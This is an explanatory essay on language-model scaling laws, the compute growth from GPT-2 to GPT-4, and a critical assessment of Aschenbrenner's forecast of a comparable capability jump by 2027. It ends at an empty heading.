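# From GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Beyond: Can Scaling Produce a Second Capability Jump of the Same Size by 2027?

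## What does it mean to scale a language model?

Scaling a language model means training a bigger neural network on more text with more computing power, in the expectation that the model will be better. OpenAI did this repeatedly between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph, while GPT-4 passed school and college exams and had, by outside estimates, roughly a thousand times as many parameters. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that people should expect a second jump of the same size by the end of 2027. Checking that forecast requires some vocabulary and two formulas, one from 2020 and one from 2022.

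### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are common words or fragments of rarer ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which an English word averaged about 1.4 tokens.

The network turns text into probabilities through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds the network existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text well but is not yet an assistant. In post-training, developers adapt the base model to follow instructions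 or reason at length. Both formulas apply only to pretraining.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared, and the model's overall loss is the average over a large sample. A token given a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. An average loss of 2.5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 12 equally likely tokens. Even a perfect model would not reach zero, because most sentences have several reasonable continuations. Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

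### Counting the compute

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. A rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues gives the total. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a token through a network with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP. Training also requires a pass backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N FLOP per token, and for D tokens of training text:

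C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with passage length, but this is a small share of the total unless passages are very long relative to the network's width.

Since the numbers grow fast, people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. The OOMs of successive increases add up, so a hundredfold increase followed by a tenfold one is 2 + 1 = 3 OOMs.

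### The first law: more compute, slightly lower loss

Kaplan's team, mostly at OpenAI, trained many small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted loss against parameters, data and compute. On logarithmic axes, the points formed straight lines. When compute was divided well between model size and data, loss was proportional to C^−0.050, where C is compute.

The exponent is so small that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. A thousand times the compute lowers it by 29%, and halving it would take about a million times. The result was still attractive because the relations held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a laboratory could forecast the loss of an expensive model from cheap ones. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that a smooth fall in loss may hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. The formula doesn't convert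 a loss into an exam grade, so any forecast of abilities needs another method for that step.

The same study recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Parameters should grow as C^0.73, so with ten times the compute, a model should be more than five times larger but train on less than twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model 530 billion, and all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens. But because data grew so slowly under this approach, the loss predicted by the compute law eventually fell below the minimum allowed by the data law, at around a trillion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws had to break down at or before that point.

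### The second law: parameters and data together

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They attributed part of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had trained its models. Training programs make smaller adjustments to a model as a run proceeds, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for reducing them in every run, whatever its length. Short runs therefore produced worse results than they could have, which led the team to underrate the value of data.

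Hoffmann's team tested the claim by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also needed less compute to run.

The formula behind this has three terms:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

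E is the loss that would remain with an ideal model, the unpredictability of text itself. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b the extra loss from having seen a finite amount of text. The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed, and rounding had made matters worse. The corrected version is:

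L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The fit reproduces the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Some of the constants are still uncertain (the standard error on 2085 is 1293), but the two exponents are precise to about 0.02.

The table compares three ways of using a thousand times more compute to scale up the small model above. Its numbers show why the two quantities should grow together.

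| Use of compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 1,000×, all on parameters | 1 trillion | 20 billion | 0.032 | 0.356 | 2.21 |
| 1,000×, all on tokens | 1 billion | 20 trillion | 0.357 | 0.028 | 2.20 |
| 1,000×, on both equally | 32 billion | 632 billion | 0.107 | 0.101 | 2.03 |

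Spending all the compute on only parameters or only text drives one term towards zero and leaves the other unchanged. The best split comes when shifting a little compute between them no longer helps. Because the exponents a and b are nearly equal, the two terms have to shrink in step. Compute is proportional to N × D, so N and D each grow as roughly the square root of compute. A thousandfold increase in compute means about 32 times more parameters and 32 times more text (35 and 29 times with the exact exponents).

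Training a model with a thousand times more parameters on a thousand times more data takes a million times more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 1 trillion parameters is the best choice only with 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute and 21 trillion tokens of data. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the figures are 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens.

### How firm is the ratio?

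"Compute-optimal" here means only that a model reaches the lowest loss for a given training budget, ignoring the cost of running it afterwards. Each token a model reads or writes takes about 2N FLOP, so a company that expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model for far longer than is compute-optimal. Meta did this with Llama 3. According to Aschenbrenner, it was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

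Even for training alone, the best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. The parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever reading they used. DeepMind's own runs therefore do imply a ratio near 20, but other data give different ratios. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no trend as compute grows.

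Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) posed a bigger challenge in *Predictable Scale*. They trained about 1,000 models and proposed a law named Farseer. In the Chinchilla formula, an extra token helps a small model as much as a large one, but they found that the benefit of data depends on model size. On runs well outside the fitted range, including a model with 25 billion parameters, Farseer's predictions were off by 0.50% on average and the Chinchilla formula's by 2.68%. Farseer also implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with compute, so 20 is too low for large models. Li and colleagues point out that recent Llama and Qwen models do use higher ratios. This is weak support, because developers would also have reason to raise the ratio to make their models cheaper to run.

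Whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute is unsettled. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) agree that size and data interact, but when they fitted a simpler formula to Farseer's own published runs, the best ratio fell with compute. On a separate set of runs at Meta, it rose. They conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture. Growing parameters and tokens equally remains a sensible default for rough arithmetic, but an exact ratio several OOMs beyond existing experiments is a guess.

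Forecasts of the loss itself need similar care. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched for curves that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest compute in each set, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, and real forecasts can be much more accurate than this worst case. *Meta Models* (2026) tested predictions on Delphi, a set of 88 runs by the Marin community, using runs with up to 333 times more compute than any in the fitted data. The Delphi team's own forecast of the loss was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149. The second error is about as large as the drop in loss from ten times more compute at that scale under the corrected constants,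 although the two figures are for different text.

### Which parameters count?

All of this assumes a dense network, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many large models now use a mixture of experts instead. Part of each layer consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model has two parameter counts. The total count covers all the parameters the model must hold in memory. The active count covers only those used to process a given token, and it is the N in the 6ND rule.

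The gap between total and active parameters can be large. One test model in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) has 12 billion total parameters, 324 million active ones and 159 billion tokens of training text. Its training compute is about 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and using total parameters in the formula would overstate that by a factor of 37. The model has 13 tokens per total parameter but 490 per active parameter. A mixture-of-experts design also lets a model reach a large total parameter count with less compute than a dense model of the same size. Hoffmann and colleagues cited two mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters, Switch and GLaM, when the largest dense models had a little over 500 billion. A claim that one model has a thousand times the parameters of another is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to total or active parameters.

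### Effective compute

Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same number of FLOP, so the number of operations doesn't fully determine how good a model is. Effective compute is meant to account for better methods too, by multiplying the physical compute of a training run by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

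Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the idea early on for image recognition. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, built it into the Chinchilla formula. They represented better algorithms by multiplying N and D by a factor that grows exponentially with time, then computed effective compute from the larger values. The switch from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's is one such algorithmic improvement. Ho and colleagues calculate that it cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time, and Aschenbrenner counts it as half an OOM or more.

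His tally of effective compute covers base models only. He puts gains from turning a base model into something that reasons in steps, uses tools or works for longer in a separate category he calls unhobbling, which has no agreed unit. The same model can also have quite different amounts of effective compute depending on the reference point. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One is the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, and the other is the rebalancing towards Chinchilla's proportions. A multiplier measured on a large run may therefore far overstate the gain on a small one.

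## What changed between GPT-2 and GPT-4?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. All three are transformers that learned to predict the next token. OpenAI published the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The public figures for GPT-4 therefore come from leaks and outside estimates.

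| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | May 2020 | March 2023 |
| Total parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | about 1.8 trillion (reported) |
| Active parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | about 280 billion (reported) |
| Training text | 40 GB | 300 billion tokens | about 13 trillion tokens (reported) |
| Training compute, FLOP | about 4 × 10²¹ (estimate) | about 3 × 10²³ (estimate) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |
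| Cost of training compute | no official figure | no official figure | about $63 million (reported) |

Unlabeled figures come from OpenAI. The estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Figures marked "reported" were leaked, and OpenAI has never confirmed them.

### Do the GPT-4 figures fit together?

The most detailed leak was Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a subscriber report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the report describes a mixture of 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two experts processing each token. Those two have 222 billion parameters, and the parts of the network that process every token bring the active count to about 280 billion. An earlier rumour, from the entrepreneur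 George Hotz, described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. That gives nearly the same total, 1.76 trillion, but two experts of that size would already have 440 billion active parameters. The total is therefore somewhat better supported than the active count.

Patel and Wong also explain why OpenAI would have chosen this design. A dense model has to load every parameter from memory for each token it writes. They calculate that a server with eight of the newest Nvidia chips of 2023 could not run a trillion-parameter dense model at 33 tokens per second, their target for keeping up with the fastest readers.

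The 6ND rule gives 6 × 2.8 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹³, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which falls inside Epoch AI's range. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software vendor's page, repeats a leaked total of 2.15 × 10²⁵, but the agreement proves little because whoever produced that number may have used the same formula. The page's hardware figures, about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, allow a partly separate check. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, so the cluster could have done at most 6 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. The leaked total would mean it ran at about a third of its peak, which is plausible for a run of this size. The reported cost is also consistent, since $63 million for 54 to 60 million chip-hours is a little over a dollar per hour. At that price, the figure covers only computing time for the final run, not salaries or failed experiments.

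GPT-2's training compute is uncertain because *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) does not report how long the model was trained. An estimate of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP implies that GPT-2 processed about 440 billion tokens, but its 40 GB of training text holds only around 10 billion, so it would have needed more than 40 passes over the data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 processed no part of its training text more than 3.4 times on average. If GPT-2 made fewer than 40 passes, it used less compute than this estimate, and the jump in compute to GPT-4 was larger than usually estimated.

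### How large was the jump?

Total parameters grew about 1,200 times, from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 to 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that raw training compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times. But the low end of the range he cites for GPT-4's compute implies growth of 2,000 times, and the leaked compute total implies about 5,400 times.

Under the Chinchilla formula, a thousandfold increase in parameters should have taken a million times more compute. It took far less because active parameters, the ones that count toward training compute, grew only about 190 times. Most of that growth came between GPT-2 and GPT-3. If the leak is right, active parameters rose only 1.6 times between GPT-3 and GPT-4, from 175 billion to 280 billion, while training tokens rose 43 times, so nearly all the extra compute went into processing more text. Training tokens per parameter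 rose from 1.7 in GPT-3, in line with the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, to about 46 per active parameter in GPT-4, well above Chinchilla's recommended 20.

Aschenbrenner then adds algorithmic efficiency, which he puts at 1 to 2 OOMs over the period. The upper figure applies his long-run trend of half an OOM per year to four years. The lower figure is based on closer to two years of progress, for two reasons. GPT-3 was a scaled-up GPT-2 with few new ideas, and Brown and colleagues confirm that it used the same architecture apart from a change to how some layers process earlier text. OpenAI also finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, months before releasing it.

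The full sum for effective compute is:

- physical compute: 3.5 to 4 OOMs
- algorithmic efficiency: 1 to 2 OOMs
- total: 4.5 to 6 OOMs, a factor of roughly 30,000 to 1,000,000

Aschenbrenner supports the algorithmic part with an argument from prices. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-3 had launched at $60 per million. The cost of running a model depends on its number of parameters, and under Chinchilla's rule parameters should grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute. If running costs stayed flat, better algorithms must have offset the added cost of those parameters, so they account for about half of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He rightly calls this calculation naive, because prices don't necessarily track running costs. According to the leak summarised by The Decoder, GPT-4 costs three times as much to run as GPT-3. No outsider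 has measured how efficient GPT-4's training was, so the algorithmic share is extrapolated from a trend, with some circumstantial support.

The total also leaves out the unhobbling that turned the base model into a chatbot.

### The part that could happen only once

Training compute rose about 75 times in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, then about 70 times in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At the long-run rate of half an order of magnitude per year, which Aschenbrenner also uses for compute, it would have grown only about 4 times in 15 months. The remaining factor of nearly 20 was possible because GPT-2 was a small experiment that used a fraction of the hardware already available. Brown and colleagues list models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters that other developers trained between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which shows that much larger training runs were already possible.

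Aschenbrenner acknowledges that some of the growth in compute came from an "overhang" of unused capacity. OpenAI went from running a modest experiment to filling a whole data centre, and then needed a new, much bigger cluster for GPT-4. GPT-4's successor doesn't have that unused capacity to draw on, so each further tenfold increase in compute has to come from new chips, new buildings and more money. Correcting the balance between parameters and data to match Chinchilla's proportions was also a one-time gain.

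### What did the jump buy?

No test in the three papers covers all three models, so the table shows the closest comparisons. In its first three rows, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were tested under similar conditions.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 76.2% | not reported | over 95% |
| CoQA: answer questions about a text (score out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 | not reported | 89 |
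| Natural Questions: recall facts without looking them up | 4.1% | 29.9% | not reported | no comparable figure |
| HellaSwag: choose the sensible ending | not reported | 79.3% | 95.3% | 95.6% |

GPT-2 did worst at practical tasks. When Radford and colleagues asked it to summarise news articles, it scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Radford and colleagues described its performance without task-specific training as "far from use-able". It was better at open-ended writing, but OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics, and that it had written about fires burning under water.

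GPT-3's main advance was its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Adding examples raised its score from 76.2% to 86.4% on LAMBADA and from 14.6% to 29.9% on Natural Questions. One of GPT-2's creators had tried 100 of the Natural Questions and got 14 right.

OpenAI moved to exams written for people when it evaluated GPT-4. The percentiles below compare the model with human test-takers. GPT-3.5 is the intermediate model from 2022.

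| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | 10th | 90th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 63rd | 99th |
| SAT Math (college admission) | 70th | 89th |
| AP Biology | 62nd–85th | 85th–100th |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

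OpenAI scored the exams with and without the questions that the model had seen in training and reported the lower score. It also found that the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions. Exam performance therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that it is due to scale.

Aschenbrenner describes the jump as one from "preschooler" to "smart high-schooler", with GPT-3 as an elementary-school pupil in between. The scores support a very large improvement but fit these labels badly. GPT-2 made mistakes when counting to five, as a small child might, yet it could name the author of *On the Origin of Species* and the founder of psychoanalysis. Aschenbrenner writes that GPT-4 beats the vast majority of high-school students on everything from AP exams to the SAT. That is true of most of the exams, but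 not of AP English Literature or AP Calculus. On the AMC 10, GPT-4 got 30 points out of 150, which is what a student could expect from guessing every answer. It also passed a bar exam, which high-school students don't take.

The comparison also relies on impressions of sample text for GPT-2 but on graded exams for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner concedes that the analogy is highly imperfect. It works as a description of how the models struck people who used them, but not as a unit of measurement, because nobody could tell from these scores how far "one more jump of the same size" would reach.

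### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Loss fell steadily throughout, but individual abilities seemed to improve much less regularly. Brown and colleagues found that the power law relating loss to compute in earlier, smaller models held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight deviation.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Scores stay near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then climb. In the GPT-3 family, three-digit addition and subtraction appeared at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.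 OpenAI suspected the architecture was at fault and proposed changing it, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, later beat chance without that change.

If abilities really arrive in jumps, nobody can predict what the next model will do by counting OOMs. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the models' answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, which is only roughly true, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵.

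| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily as the model improves. The last column stays near zero and then rises sharply, although both describe the same answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, they found that even the smallest model was slightly better than chance, which a shorter test could not detect. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many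 of the examples of sudden jumps. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full credit or none on multiple-choice questions. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under a rule that gives credit for assigning more probability to the right option.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that this doesn't explain why scores then rise sharply or help predict at what scale they will. Scientists quoted in Quanta Magazine also thought the argument about metrics did not fully explain away emergence. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, some discontinuities remain even when the metric is changed.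 For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the question as contested.

The reply is less useful for forecasting than it first seems. Users often care about the strict score, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. Smooth underlying progress makes that score predictable only if forecasters know which quantity to track and how it converts into success.

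OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in two cases. Shortly after the main training run began, it forecast GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code by fitting a power law with a constant term to results from small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was very accurate. Before training ended, OpenAI also recorded predictions for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, based on models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate. Taking the logarithm undoes the multiplication in the table above, so a sharp rise in the success rate becomes a gradual curve. The problems were sorted by difficulty into six groups, and the predictions were close for all but the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

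The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and conceded that some abilities remain hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a test on which earlier models had done worse as they grew, a trend that GPT-4 reversed. The report contains no advance forecast of GPT-4's widely reported exam results, including its bar exam score.

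## What is the argument for a second jump by 2027?

When Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024, GPT-4 was 15 months old and no clearly better model had appeared. Some commentators concluded that deep learning had hit a wall. In *Situational Awareness*, he replied that the next generation was still in the works, and that counting the inputs would show roughly how good to expect it to be. His argument has five steps:

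1. Training compute for the leading models has grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year for a decade and a half. By the end of 2027 it will very likely have grown 2 OOMs beyond GPT-4, on a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Growth of 3 OOMs, on a cluster costing over $100 billion, is plausible.
2. Algorithmic efficiency has also grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year. By the end of 2027 it should add 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2.
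3. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their OOMs add up. The total is 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of 5, or a factor of 100,000.
4. Models get predictably better with each OOM of effective compute. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 4.5 to 6 OOMs, so a similar number should bring a similar improvement.
5. Unhobbling comes on top, and turns the chatbot into an agent that works like a remote colleague.

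The best guess of 5 OOMs is close to what two trends of 0.5 OOMs a year each would produce between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027, which is 4.8 OOMs. Over the four years he mentions, they would add up to only 4.

The same rates leave little margin for matching the first jump by 2027, though. At 1 OOM a year, gaining the 4.5 to 6 OOMs of the first jump would take until between September 2027 and March 2029. Counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 already existed inside OpenAI, moves both dates seven months earlier. At the bottom of his range, 3 OOMs, the second jump would be clearly smaller than the first. Physical compute supplied 3.5 to 4 OOMs of the first jump but only 2 to 3 of the projected one, so better algorithms have to contribute a larger share.

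Aschenbrenner thinks unhobbling matters about as much as the other two drivers. His best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time. With the same base model, the version OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time, and a version with better post-training, tools and supporting software succeeded nearly 40% of the time.

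Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the next gains to come from giving models the background a new employee picks up in the first month, letting them operate a computer, and letting them think for longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months.

### GPT-4 in a minute

To show how large 5 OOMs is, Aschenbrenner supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train and says that a leading laboratory in 2027 could train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 minutes, or 5.1 OOMs more than one minute. The result depends heavily on where in his range the total falls:

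| Growth in effective compute | Time to train a model as good as GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 4 OOMs | 13 minutes |
| 5 OOMs | 78 seconds |
| 6 OOMs | 8 seconds |

One way to reach 5 OOMs is to use a cluster a thousand times as powerful as GPT-4's and a training method that needs a hundredth of the operations. Nobody could really split one training run across enough chips to finish it in a minute, and Aschenbrenner notes that the real equivalent would be more like training 1,440 such models in a day. The illustration also shows only how much easier it becomes to train a model at GPT-4's level. Only the fourth step of the argument addresses how good a model would be if it used the whole cluster for three months.

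### What exactly did he predict?

Aschenbrenner moves between two standards of success in his forecast. The first is that by the end of 2027, models will be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2, which he says people should expect. The second is that models will be able to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which he calls "strikingly plausible", a weaker claim. This second standard is also what he means by AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs. Elsewhere in the chapter he is bolder, writing that the world is on course for AGI by 2027 and that such systems will be able to do basically every job that can be done remotely.

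A model could meet either standard without the other. It might answer expert questions far better than GPT-4 and still fail at a week-long project. Conversely, Aschenbrenner suspects that a remote worker may not need a base model much better than GPT-4, in which case unhobbling could produce an automated researcher without the full 5 OOMs. Counting OOMs therefore supports the claim about the size of the jump much more directly than the claim about the work models could do. But the claim about work matters more to the rest of his series, because he expects millions of automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

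He attached no test and no probability to either standard. The deadline for both is the end of December 2027.

### The ways out he left himself

Aschenbrenner names several ways the forecast could fail. The most serious is the data wall, the point at which there is too little new human-written text to keep scaling pretraining in the usual way. He sees a "very real chance" that progress stalls there, leaving language models about as important as the internet but well short of AGI. Unhobbling might also fall short and produce expert chatbots instead of expert colleagues, or the long-running trends might break. A breakthrough could also bring AGI sooner. He excludes robotics from the forecast, which may take longer, and allows that laws or social choices could delay adoption in fields such as medicine.

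Kannegieter (2024) complains in *AI Timelines and National Security* that much firmer headline claims overshadow these qualifiers. The complaint is fair, and the missing probabilities make the problem worse. If progress had stalled for lack of data, a reader could not have told whether the forecast was wrong or the forecaster had considered this exception likely.

He argues that if AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it may be a long way off. In his view, people who are unsure when it will arrive should spread their uncertainty over OOMs of effective compute rather than over years. He expects about 10 OOMs in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, gave 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best. Much of the current growth can happen only once, because spending cannot rise far beyond a trillion dollars per cluster, chips can be specialised for AI only so far, and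 most of the available talent will soon be working in the field.

### How much can one jump prove?

The fourth step is to predict a second jump from a single earlier one, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In *AGI by 2027?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this projection assumes progress will continue in the same way and leaves out problems such as the models' false statements, their weak planning and the limited supply of energy. He also thought the trend no longer held, since no model in 2024 was as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been ahead of the best models of 2020.

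In defence of the extrapolation, Aschenbrenner argues that the trend goes back much further than GPT-2. He combines early scaling laws with later estimates and finds a consistent trend over more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute. He also cites the poor record of people who doubted it would continue. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well models would do by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best models went from about 5% to 50%, which was above the top of the forecasters' range.

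Marcus's point about 2024 is weaker than it looks, because the trend itself predicted a smaller improvement by mid-2024. On Aschenbrenner's figures, GPT-3 to GPT-4 took roughly 3 to 4 OOMs of effective compute, while two years at the trend rate add only 2. But the long record doesn't fully answer the objection. It shows that loss falls smoothly over fifteen OOMs, whereas the effect of 5 OOMs on what a model can do at work had been observed only once, or twice if GPT-3 counts as a halfway point. A list of failed sceptics also doesn't show how often optimists were wrong.

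Kannegieter makes the same point about reliability. If a research agent hallucinates, or makes up, even a small share of its results and then builds on them, its work soon becomes worthless, yet the 165-page series mentions hallucination only once. Many of his other examples, such as GPT-4's failures at long arithmetic, describe 2024 models and are weak evidence of what later models can do. His concern that errors accumulate over a long project is harder to dismiss, but it matters far more for whether models meet the research standard than for the size of the jump.

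### A ladder without equal rungs

Orders of magnitude (OOMs) measure inputs in equal steps, but Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to schoolchildren of different ages has no such unit for abilities. Marcus calls the link between the two arbitrary and says it assumes the conclusion. He adds that he would not hire GPT-4 for most jobs teenagers do, even if it had a robot body, and that bright high-school students do original science projects.

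Aschenbrenner comes closest to quantifying his comparison of GPT models to schoolchildren when he remarks that AI is developing about three times as fast as a child. Going from preschool to the end of high school takes about 13 years, and the GPT models covered that range in four. Another five years at that pace would take the "child" into its early thirties, about the age of a researcher with a new doctorate and some experience. However, nothing connects a year of growing up to an order of magnitude of compute.

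Aschenbrenner blames most of GPT-4's failures on hobbling and says the raw intelligence is "(mostly) there". This makes his comparison of models to students of different ages harder to test, because any childish mistake can be attributed to a hobbled high-schooler. A better reply is that the forecast doesn't need the comparison. Employers and testers can check whether a model can do a research engineer's job without deciding what age it resembles. The claim that the second jump will be as large as the first can't be checked this way, and it needs some other scale before anyone can confirm or refute it.

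### Is unhobbling counted twice?

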